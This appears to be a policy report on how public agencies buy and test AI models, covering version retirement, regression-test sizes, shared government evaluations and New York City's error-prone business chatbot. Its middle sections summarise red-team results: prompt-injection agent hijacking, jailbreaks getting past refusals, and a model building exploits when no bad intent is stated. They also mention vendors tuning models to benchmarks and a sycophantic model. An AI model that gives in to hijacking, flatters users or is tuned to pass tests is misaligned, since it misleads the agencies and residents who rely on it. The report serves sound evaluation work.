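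| Settings | Partly; the newest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts temperature, which controls how much answers vary |
| Filters | No general right at any of these vendors |
| Routing | No general right; an agency can fix its own choice of model but not the vendor's choice of servers |
| Serving software | No; Microsoft comes closest, with a statement that security patches do not affect outputs |

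Microsoft makes the clearest commitment on weights, saying they are fixed for every generally available model in Azure Government, its cloud for US public bodies. OpenAI offers dated versions of many models. Anthropic's older models also have dated names, but newer ones have names like claude-opus-5-5, so a buyer should ask for written confirmation that such a name always refers to the same weights.

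Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google Cloud has offered aliases that switch automatically to the latest stable version of a Gemini model. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI most recently changed it on November 24, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. These names are convenient for trying new models, but an agency that uses one in its software accepts changes it hasn't tested.

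### How long vendors keep a version

Even a pinned version lasts only until the vendor retires it. Retirement terms differ between developers and clouds, and sometimes between two clouds that sell the same model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers the platforms that Anthropic operates, while AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and *Model lifecycle* cover older and newer models on Amazon Bedrock, respectively.

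| Where the agency gets the model | Notice before retirement | How long the version stays |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; as little as 2 weeks for previews | No general minimum |
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days | A "not sooner than" date for each model, usually about a year after launch |
| Google Cloud, terms of May 2026 | No fixed period; Google announces a date once the next stable version is out | Varies; at least 16 months for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
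| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before September 7, 2026 | At least 6 months | At least 12 months |
| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | 6 months for most, 45 days for others | On the model's card, where there is a minimum |
| Azure Government | Date set at launch; reminders at least 60 and 30 days before | Generally 18 months from the commercial launch |

Buyers should check these terms again before each renewal. A version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* from around September 2024 promised six months' notice for most models, three times the current minimum. OpenAI's current policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on January 14, 2027, three months after the notice of October 14, without explaining why these models get less than six months. Google, by contrast, has postponed at least one shutdown date, giving an image model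 more than five extra months in September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Finished products can change much sooner than the API. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, while leaving the API unchanged. An agency whose staff used the model in ChatGPT had 15 days to prepare, but software that used it through the API could continue for almost another year.

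A cloud provider may keep a model longer than its developer does. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on November 30, 2026, but AWS will keep it on Bedrock in many regions until April 8, 2027. In AWS's US government regions, Claude 3 Haiku stayed available until September 10, 2026, almost five months after Anthropic retired it. But AWS lists only 34 days' notice for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its London region, from October 10 to November 13, 2026, rather than the six months a British agency would expect if it read only the general policy.

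Azure Government customers have plenty of time to plan for a model's retirement, but they may have little time to test its replacement. They can try the replacement in Microsoft's commercial cloud about 90 days before the old model retires, but in the government cloud they may have only about 30. An agency that cannot put its real cases on the commercial cloud may therefore have only about a month to test the replacement on them. Microsoft also upgrades some types of deployment automatically. When the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired in March 2026, Microsoft moved those deployments to GPT-4.1 if it was available in the same region and deployment type. Customers with reserved capacity had to move themselves.

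An agency that buys a model through a cloud provider also cannot count on the developer to warn it when the model is being retired. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells cloud customers to check which retirement dates apply to them, so the agency needs someone responsible for checking.

### How many cases a regression test needs

When a replacement arrives, the agency needs enough test cases to distinguish a real decline from luck. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of cases and the agency wants to know if the new one fails on 4%. That sounds like a small difference, but on 100,000 letters a year it means 2,000 more bad ones. The usual formula for the number of cases per version is:

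n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or roughly 1,140 cases per version.

Smaller tests often miss a doubling of the failure rate.

| Cases per version | Expected failures, old and new | Chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% | New failure rate the test would detect 80% of the time |
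|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 and 4 | About 13% | About 12% |
| 300 | 6 and 12 | About 30% | About 6.6% |
| 600 | 12 and 24 | About 53% | About 5% |
| 1,140 | 23 and 46 | About 80% | 4% |

The formula is only approximate when failures are this rare, especially for the 100-case test. Still, an agency that runs 100 cases and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether a change of this size occurred. The benefits office in the earlier example, with 600 enquiries, would have roughly an even chance of detecting one.

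The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Ten rewordings or ten runs of the same question count as closer to one case than ten. An agency with 200 good questions therefore cannot reach 1,140 cases by repeating them, although some repetition helps show how much the answers vary.

Testing both versions on the same cases, as the benefits office did, can reduce the number needed. In the best case, the new version fails every case the old one failed plus an equal number of others, and about 390 cases are enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated cases, the agency still needs about 1,140. It won't know which applies until it has run the test, so it would be wise to prepare more than 390.

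Marking 2,280 answers at three minutes each, as before, takes 114 hours of staff time. The computing is cheap by comparison. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, gives late-stage Bedrock prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, running 1,140 cases, each with 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost about $27. Software can do some of the marking, but staff should check a sample of its decisions.

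Even a large test might have missed the Claude routing fault in its early weeks, when it affected 0.8% of requests. If every misrouted request had produced a failure, the fault would have raised a 2% failure rate to about 2.8%, and detecting that rise would take almost 6,000 cases per version. The weekly test of 50 enquiries suggested earlier would have had only a one-in-three chance of including a misrouted request. In a test run during the worst hour, about eight of the 50 would have gone to the wrong server, and staff might well have noticed. Agencies also need an easy way for staff to report odd answers, since user reports led Anthropic to the cause.

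An agency that tests every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if the model does not change. It can deal with these by repeating the test with fresh cases before it complains to the vendor.

### The case against long pinning

Vendors and buyers both have good reasons not to keep every version running, and the most serious is security. In OpenAI's tests, prompt injections succeeded about three times as often on GPT-5.6 Sol as on Astra, so an agency that stayed on Sol after Astra came out would have kept a model more vulnerable to these attacks. Attackers also have longer to study a model that stays in service. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model with shortened notice if it finds a security or compliance problem, and it would be hard to argue that a customer's right to pin a version should override this.

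Old versions also take up computing capacity, which is why Anthropic says it retires models. It acknowledges that retirement forces users to migrate and prevents researchers from continuing their comparisons. Someone has to pay for the capacity, and on Bedrock, customers who stay on some older models through the last months of the notice period should expect higher prices, which the developer sets.

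An agency that pins a model version for years also misses improvements and faces a bigger change when it has to upgrade. OpenAI, for example, recommends that users of the 2024 versions of GPT-4o switch to GPT-6 Luna. Moving across several generations at once is likely to break more instructions and makes it harder to work out which change caused a problem. Pinning can also preserve a fault. A customer that had pinned the sycophantic GPT-4o would have kept the flattery after everyone else had the old version back.

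These arguments are strong against indefinite pinning but weaker against keeping a version long enough to test its replacement. A 90-day overlap on the agency's own platform would leave time to run a 1,140-case test, get corrections from the vendor and test again, and the vendor would have to run both models for only a few months. OpenAI already offers some developers the possibility of dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so keeping an older model running longer is evidently feasible in some cases, at a price.

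If a problem appears after the switch, the agency can roll back to the previous version, provided it still has access. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for all of ChatGPT in about a day, which suggests that rollback is fairly easy technically while the old version still exists. On Bedrock, however, customers may lose access to a model in its notice period after 15 days without using it. An agency that moves all its work to the new version and keeps the old one only for emergencies could therefore lose the old one unless it keeps sending it some requests.

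Approving security fixes separately would answer much of the security objection. A contract could let the vendor install patches at any time if they leave the model's answers unchanged, as Microsoft does in Azure Government. If a fix affects answers, as a stricter filter against prompt injection might, the vendor could install it immediately in an emergency and otherwise give the agency a few days to test it first. The two sides would still have to agree on what counts as an emergency. Vendors would also need to test whether a patch leaves answers unchanged, since Anthropic's engineers did not expect their August changes to make Claude worse.

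An agency that needs one version for many years can run an open-weight model, but it has to use its own servers because a hosting provider can withdraw the model. AWS, for example, plans to remove two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, on March 30, 2027, from the Bedrock regions it lists. On its own servers, the agency can keep every part of the version unchanged, including the filters and serving software. But it must handle its own security, and it may run into compiler and configuration faults like Anthropic's, with fewer engineers to fix them and far fewer users to report them.

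## Tests run once for many agencies: USAi and the US evaluation centre

Few agencies can spend 114 hours marking answers every time a vendor replaces a model, but they could avoid most of that work if one body tested each model and shared the results. The US federal government has two arrangements of this kind. GSA runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can compare several companies' models before they buy. The Department of Commerce has an evaluation centre that tests advanced models for national security risks, sometimes before release. The two agreed in early 2026 to work together, a sensible way to combine GSA's knowledge of what agencies buy with the centre's testing expertise.

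### What USAi measures

GSA launched USAi in August 2025. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reported that it would start with models from four major companies, but not xAI's Grok. FedTech (2025) describes three parts: a chatbot that lets federal staff use the different models, an API for automated work, and a console for controlling access and evaluating models. An agency could use the API to run its own test questions on several models in bulk.

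The console also gives agencies the USAi team's own tests, which USAi says cover "model performance, accuracy, and safety". David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said at a FedScoop event in September 2025 that the platform compares models head to head, records signs of bias, and shows agencies the scores. "Safety" could mean that a model refuses harmful requests, resists hidden instructions, or both. Before an agency compares a USAi score with a vendor's claim, it should find out which tasks the score covers, how GSA marked them, and which version of the model GSA tested.

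The console also tracks usage and cost. These figures help with budgets but are weak evidence of quality. For example, OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o went well partly because users liked the model.

USAi affects purchases only indirectly. Agencies can try models there and then buy through the normal federal marketplace, so a model's score does not determine whether its vendor is approved or excluded. The choice of models on the platform may matter more than the scores, because busy officials will probably compare only the models they can see there. A product that an integrator builds on one of those models still needs its own test.

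GSA's AI strategy lists USAi alongside the OneGov agreements, the government-wide deals GSA negotiates with AI companies. GSA therefore helps agencies compare products while encouraging them to use deals it has made for some of those products. This is convenient for buyers, but it is also a good reason to have someone outside GSA choose the tests.

GSA offered USAi to agencies at no cost at launch. USAi has since ended the free trial and announced a paid shared service, with rates to be published later. If the rates are high, small agencies may drop out, although they have the most to gain from tests run by others.

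### The Commerce Department's centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

CAISI gets early access to models through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, covering joint research and evaluations before release. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

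The tests concern national security, as the title of NIST's announcement indicates. They mostly address claims about dangerous capabilities, which an ordinary buyer can rarely test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a recent addition, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published in October to help agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry.

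A separate White House scheme is much harder for buyers to use. On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures or the starting date. While the framework remains unpublished, buyers can learn almost nothing from a vendor's claim to comply with it.

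CAISI's agreement with GSA could make CAISI's expertise easier to use in ordinary purchasing. According to the news site Executive Gov, CAISI will supply ways of measuring security, reliability and performance on an agency's own tasks, guidelines for assessments before deployment, and tools for measuring performance afterwards. MeriTalk reports that it will also select and interpret benchmarks and do hands-on testing. USAi's scores would then come from a qualified body outside GSA. GSA describes the goal as helping agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, but those two aims will sometimes conflict, because a test that finds a serious fault slows adoption.

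CAISI publishes testing guidance and assessments of particular models, both of which buyers can use. The guidance includes drafts on automated benchmarks and on measuring how much a model helps its users. NIST's list of the centre's work since mid-2025 includes assessments of models from three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American models appear in these reports as comparisons, so an agency choosing between two American products can get some useful numbers but will not find a full report on either.

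### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what a well-equipped government tester can do. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to rule out errors in its own set-up. Any agency testing an open-weight model should do the same, because otherwise it may mistake a server configuration problem for a fault in the model.

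CAISI measured what the American models could do using versions with the surrounding safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot access. It tested their security and refusals on the publicly available versions.

The table gives some of the capability scores, in percent.

| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
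| ExploitBench: attacking part of the Chrome browser | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

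The science benchmark is nearly saturated, so a buyer who looked only at those results might conclude that the four models were about equally good. The three mathematics tests CAISI ran are also nearly saturated, with all four models scoring 95% or more on each.

Z.ai, the vendor of GLM-5.2, had placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

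To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model succeeds is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point difference in ability corresponds to a tenfold difference in odds. By this method, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

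The same arithmetic is a warning against reading too much into one private test. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-Bench and by 19 on PortBench, which looks like a sign that it had been tuned to the public questions. But PortBench is harder for both models, and in odds Opus is ahead by a factor of about 2.2 on each test. Against GPT-5.5, on the other hand, the factor rises from 1.4 to 5.0. GLM-5.2 may have been tuned to SWE-Bench, or GPT-5.5 may simply be unusually good at rewriting programs. (The odds are a rough guide here, because both scores count the checks a program passes and not whole tasks.)

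CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses a prompt injection to make an assistant carry out a harmful task. The models worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendars and documents. For each model and situation, CAISI found which of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of cases, then tried that attack on another set. None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

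CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the zero result from the public attacks, so a buyer should ask whether the attackers could adapt their attacks to the model.

The results on refusals were also mixed. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building working attacks step by step and state no bad intent. With only ten tasks, a model that refuses 26% of such tasks would still refuse none about one time in 20, but the contrast with the openly malicious requests is clear. GLM-5.2 answered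 sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

An agency can apply these results fairly directly only if it runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers. CAISI did not test the model through Z.ai's API or other hosts, and warns that security and refusals in particular may differ there. The report also does not measure how often the model misreads a claimant's letter.

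### What agencies gain by sharing

Shared tests make better use of scarce experts. GAO found a shortage of them at every agency it audited, and very few agencies could build anything like CAISI's simulated office. Sharing also saves time on simple work such as marking answers. If 30 agencies each ran the 1,140-case comparison described earlier, their staff would spend about 3,420 hours on marking, compared with 114 hours for one shared test.

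A central tester also has more bargaining power. A developer might reasonably refuse to give a small agency a version of its model without safeguards, because each additional copy adds a risk of misuse. It can more easily give one to a single government team with secure servers and a standing agreement.

A buyer can compare two models properly only if one tester runs both in the same way, or at least gives each its best settings under published rules. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. CAISI's SWE-Bench scores also tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. Two vendors' system cards could therefore show a gap of several points between equally good models.

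Vendors benefit too, because a shared test could spare them from supporting a separate benchmark for each agency under GSA's new clause.

### Keeping the questions secret

Vendors have more reason to tune a model to a shared test than to one agency's private test, because a good score could help them sell to the whole government. The questions also leak more easily when many agencies can use them. Even without intending to cheat, a vendor's engineers might see a low score on a known benchmark, fix that weakness, and leave similar ones alone.

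The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. NIST has begun keeping questions secret in its AI Technology Evaluation, a programme separate from CAISI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive data, in what NIST calls a "sequestered testbed environment". The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). Tests of most of the office work that agencies want models for will therefore have to wait.

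Replacing questions takes a lot of expert time. Suppose GSA kept a bank of 1,200 questions about ordinary government work and replaced a quarter of them every three months, which would require 1,200 new questions a year. If it took two hours to write each question, check it and agree on the right answer, the work would take 2,400 hours a year, or nearly a year and a half of one expert's working time. The federal government could easily supply that time, but a single agency would struggle to.

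New questions also make it harder to compare this year's scores with last year's, because the new set may be easier. Testers can keep some old questions in each round and use item response theory to put both sets on one scale, but the old questions are most likely to have leaked.

Secrecy also makes it harder for vendors and the public to catch a faulty test. CAISI's mix of public and private benchmarks is a reasonable compromise. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public benchmarks, and if they get the same results, there is more reason to trust the private ones.

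Secret questions must still reach the model, which usually means sending them to the vendor's servers. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop methods for evaluations in which the model, the data or the benchmark cannot be shared for reasons such as intellectual property or national security. If the methods work at an affordable price, both the vendor's weights and the government's questions could stay private.

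### When every agency has the same blind spot

A poor test does more harm when agencies share it, because it misleads every agency that relies on it rather than just the one that wrote it. For example, if CAISI had tried only the 30 openly malicious requests in its report, agencies would have read that GLM-5.2 refuses most requests for help with hacking. They would not have learned that it readily builds attacks when nobody mentions a bad purpose.

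Averages can also hide a local failure. Suppose 30 agencies each contribute 40 cases to a common test, and the old model fails on 2% of them. The new model does equally well for 29 agencies but fails on 20% of the cases from the thirtieth, perhaps because it confuses two benefits with similar names. The overall failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.6%, a change that a test of 1,200 cases would almost certainly not detect. If GSA reported the results separately, the thirtieth agency would see about eight failures where it used to see one. Separate reports would also produce more false alarms. With 30 comparisons at the 5% significance level, one or two agencies would see an apparent decline or improvement in each round by chance.

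A second tester is another protection. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. This is consistent with CAISI's comparison to a model four months older, which makes the hacking result more credible. But two testers who study hacking can both overlook errors in benefits advice. To find those, an agency needs [tests of its own use](<>), designed by people who know the rules.

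### Who decides what to test

Political priorities affect which models and risks a government tester examines. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging adoption of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only supporting secure deployment is close to what a public buyer needs, and none of the five concerns whether a model answers residents' questions correctly.

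These priorities help explain why the published assessments are of Chinese models, but there are other reasons. CAISI can test open weights without anyone's permission, while developers who share an unreleased model in confidence may expect the results to stay private. The GLM-5.2 report does not read like propaganda. CAISI said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and found it more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models. Political pressure may affect which reports CAISI publishes more than what it writes in them.

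Concern about the centre's independence has since grown. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could bring the centre the prominence and money it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director.

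The same story reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. The halt was not complete, since the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and has issued guidance under its new name. Irregular publication is still a problem for buyers, even if every report is accurate, because an agency cannot tell whether a missing report means the centre never tested a model, found nothing of interest, or found something it could not publish.

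A fixed rule would help by requiring publication of the list of models tested, the topics covered and a short summary within a set period, with sensitive details removed. This would cost little money, but developers might share less before release if they knew that bad results would become public. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal. It argues that AI safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose, and calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would make testers somewhat more independent of both vendors and politicians, but someone would still have to pay for the body and appoint the people who run it.

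### How quickly results go out of date

CAISI assesses models quickly, but developers release new ones at about the same pace. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17, 2026, 31 days after the model's release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 28 days later, and CAISI's assessment of that model took another 34 days. A buyer who wanted the newest GLM model therefore had no CAISI assessment of it for more than half of the period from mid-June to mid-September.

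Tests of two GLM versions show why an agency should not assume that a new version of a model is as robust as the old one. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, and used different tests from CAISI's, so the figures do not prove that the new version is worse.

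GSA could rerun the automated parts of a shared test whenever a model on USAi changes. The computing would be cheap, as the earlier estimate of $27 for 1,140 cases suggests, but experts would still have to check the marking and devise new attacks. A small centre cannot do that for every release, so it would have to prioritise, perhaps starting with the models that most agencies use. Every score should be published with the test date, the exact model version and the safeguards in use, so that agencies can tell when results are for a model they can no longer buy.

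## Tests for one use: New York City's business chatbot

The shared tests that GSA and CAISI run are unlikely to cover whether a restaurant in New York City may refuse cash. A law the city enacted in 2020 prohibits this, but in 2024 the city's own chatbot for business owners answered that restaurants could do it. The city had connected a well-known commercial AI service to its official web pages, which probably seemed a safe design. The city has produced very little evidence that it tested the chatbot on the laws that business owners ask about.

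### What the city launched

New York announced the chatbot on October 16, 2023, as part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring city services together. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", including advice on avoiding violations and fines. In the same announcement, the office introduced a plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools and standards for buying them, so the chatbot was in public use before either existed.

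Microsoft's Azure AI services powered the chatbot, and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran it with help from vendors. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000. The cost of running it is unclear.

The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, published its first investigation of the chatbot on March 29, 2024. The table combines chatbot errors reported in The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* with some that the Associated Press found a few days later and described in *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024).

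| Subject | The chatbot's answer | The actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants who use them | Refusing them is illegal, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
| Cash | A restaurant can go cash-free | Businesses must accept cash |
| Tips | An employer can take a share | An employer cannot, though tips sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
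| Lockouts | A landlord can lock out a tenant | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home can conceal them | Federal rules forbid this |
| Harassment complaints | An employer can fire a worker who complains of sexual harassment | This is illegal retaliation |
| Food waste | Businesses need not compost | The city's waste rules require it |

The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It once told a Markup reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten colleagues asked, all ten got the wrong answer. The Markup found similar errors in other languages. The journalists were looking for mistakes, so their results do not give an overall error rate. Nobody knows whether a business acted on the false advice.

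### Why a good benchmark score would not have helped

General-knowledge benchmarks contain few, if any, questions about one city's business rules. Even a benchmark on American law might have been misleading, because in much of the United States a shop may refuse cash and a landlord may refuse housing vouchers. A model that had learned those rules well could give confident but wrong answers about New York, where the rules differ.

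An average score would also have hidden the problem, as it can in a test shared by many agencies. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions included ten on New York business law and the model missed all ten, its score would fall by only one percentage point. Refusal tests would not have caught it either, because asking about tips is not a harmful request.

The fault may also have been outside the model, for example if the software retrieved the wrong page or no city page stated the rule plainly. Microsoft declined to answer The Markup's questions about its role in building the chatbot, so it is hard to tell which part failed. Testing the finished chatbot would have caught the errors either way.

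### The city's defence and the dispute over accuracy

City officials argued that a pilot program makes mistakes and improves with use. An OTI spokesperson said the chatbot "has already provided thousands of people with timely, accurate answers". Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged errors but kept the chatbot online, saying "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible".

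Adams had a point, because real users ask things no tester would think of. But questions about cash, tips and vouchers are predictable, and an official who enforces the laws on these subjects could have written them in an afternoon. The city could also have started with a small group of invited users who knew they were testing an experimental chatbot.

Within days, the city labelled the chatbot "a beta product" and told visitors not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

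By then the city was measuring accuracy. OTI reported that more than 95% of answers were accurate each week and that about 2.25% drew negative feedback. The city's elected comptroller, who audits its agencies, disputed these results and reported very different figures in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

Much of the disagreement was about which denominator to use. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those were negative. That is 71% of the people who gave a rating and about 2.3% of all questions. Neither figure measures accuracy well, because users who gave no rating may be unhappy and annoyed users may be more likely to give one. OTI based its accuracy rate on the number of prompts recorded. When the auditors used the number of questions asked instead, the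 weekly rates for August ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

The auditors also ran their own tests. They asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, and the chatbot replied that it had no information. When they repeated the question word for word, it gave a detailed answer. It failed on the query "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the auditors moved "kid" to the end. Such failures may most affect people who are still learning English.

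OTI disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to red-team the chatbot, which it said it was already doing. In its reply, printed by the New York City Comptroller (2025), it argued that the auditors lacked the technical expertise to assess the programme. But the only record it provided of its 2023 chatbot testing was a one-page summary, which did not show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

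Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. By February 4 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website.

### A test the city could have run

The city could have started by listing the laws that the chatbot's answers must not contradict. Each agency that enforces rules on businesses would have named the rules that owners most often break or ask about, with the penalty and official source for each. Sixty rules would have covered a lot, probably including every subject in the table above.

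Officials would then write questions based on real enquiries from phone calls, emails and service counters, with personal details removed. They would agree on the right answers and keep the questions and answers from the vendor and the staff who adjust the chatbot. OMB similarly requires federal agencies to withhold their test data from vendors, and a city can adopt the practice voluntarily.

Someone needs to be responsible for the answer key, because rules change. In *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, Broome (2026) quotes British trade officials describing a Google search for the cost of setting up a charity. Google's AI summary gave fees of £40 by post and £13 online, but since February 1, 2026, incorporating a company had cost £124 by post and £100 online. A test written in January would have marked the old fees as correct, so officials should update the key whenever a rule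 changes and include some questions about recent changes.

Marking should reflect how much harm an error could cause, since "inaccurate" covers both a missing web link and an answer that encourages someone to break the law. The pass marks below are examples that a city could adjust.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Someone who follows the answer breaks the law or loses a right | "Your restaurant can refuse cash" | None |
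| Costly | Following it wastes time or money | An out-of-date licence fee | At most 3% |
| Incomplete | True, but leaves out something the person needs | Names the permit but not the deadline | At most 10% |
| No answer | Declines a question it should answer | No information on restaurant trash | At most 15% |

Testers should ask each question in at least three ways. One version could be neutral, one could imitate someone writing in a second language, and one could assume the wrong answer ("I can keep part of my waiters' tips, right?"). They should also repeat some questions word for word. If any version produces a severe error, the chatbot should fail that question, because residents won't know which wordings to avoid.

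The city should write down the pass marks, and which questions count in the total, before anyone sees a result. Officials who have already announced a launch will be tempted to decide afterwards that 92% was good enough. OTI and the auditors might have argued much less if they had settled in advance whether an unanswered question counted as a failure.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a chatbot makes a severe error on a share p of enquiries. The chance that n independent questions reveal none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough questions to bring that chance down to 5%:

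n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For a rate of 1%, n is 299, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. So a city that asks about 300 questions and sees no severe errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, because if the rate were 1% or higher, the test would find no severe errors at most 5% of the time. At MyCity's traffic of roughly 1,100 questions a month, a 1% rate would mean about 11 severe errors a month, and a 0.1% rate about one.

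A single severe error weakens the conclusion considerably.

| Severe errors found | Highest rate that 300 questions leave plausible | Questions needed to support a rate below 1% | Questions needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 | About 6,290 |

A city that finds one error in 299 questions cannot ask another 174 and use the second row. If it planned to stop after a clean first round but continue after one error, a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the city corrects the faulty answer and tests again, it needs fresh questions, because it already knows that one of the original 299 will pass.

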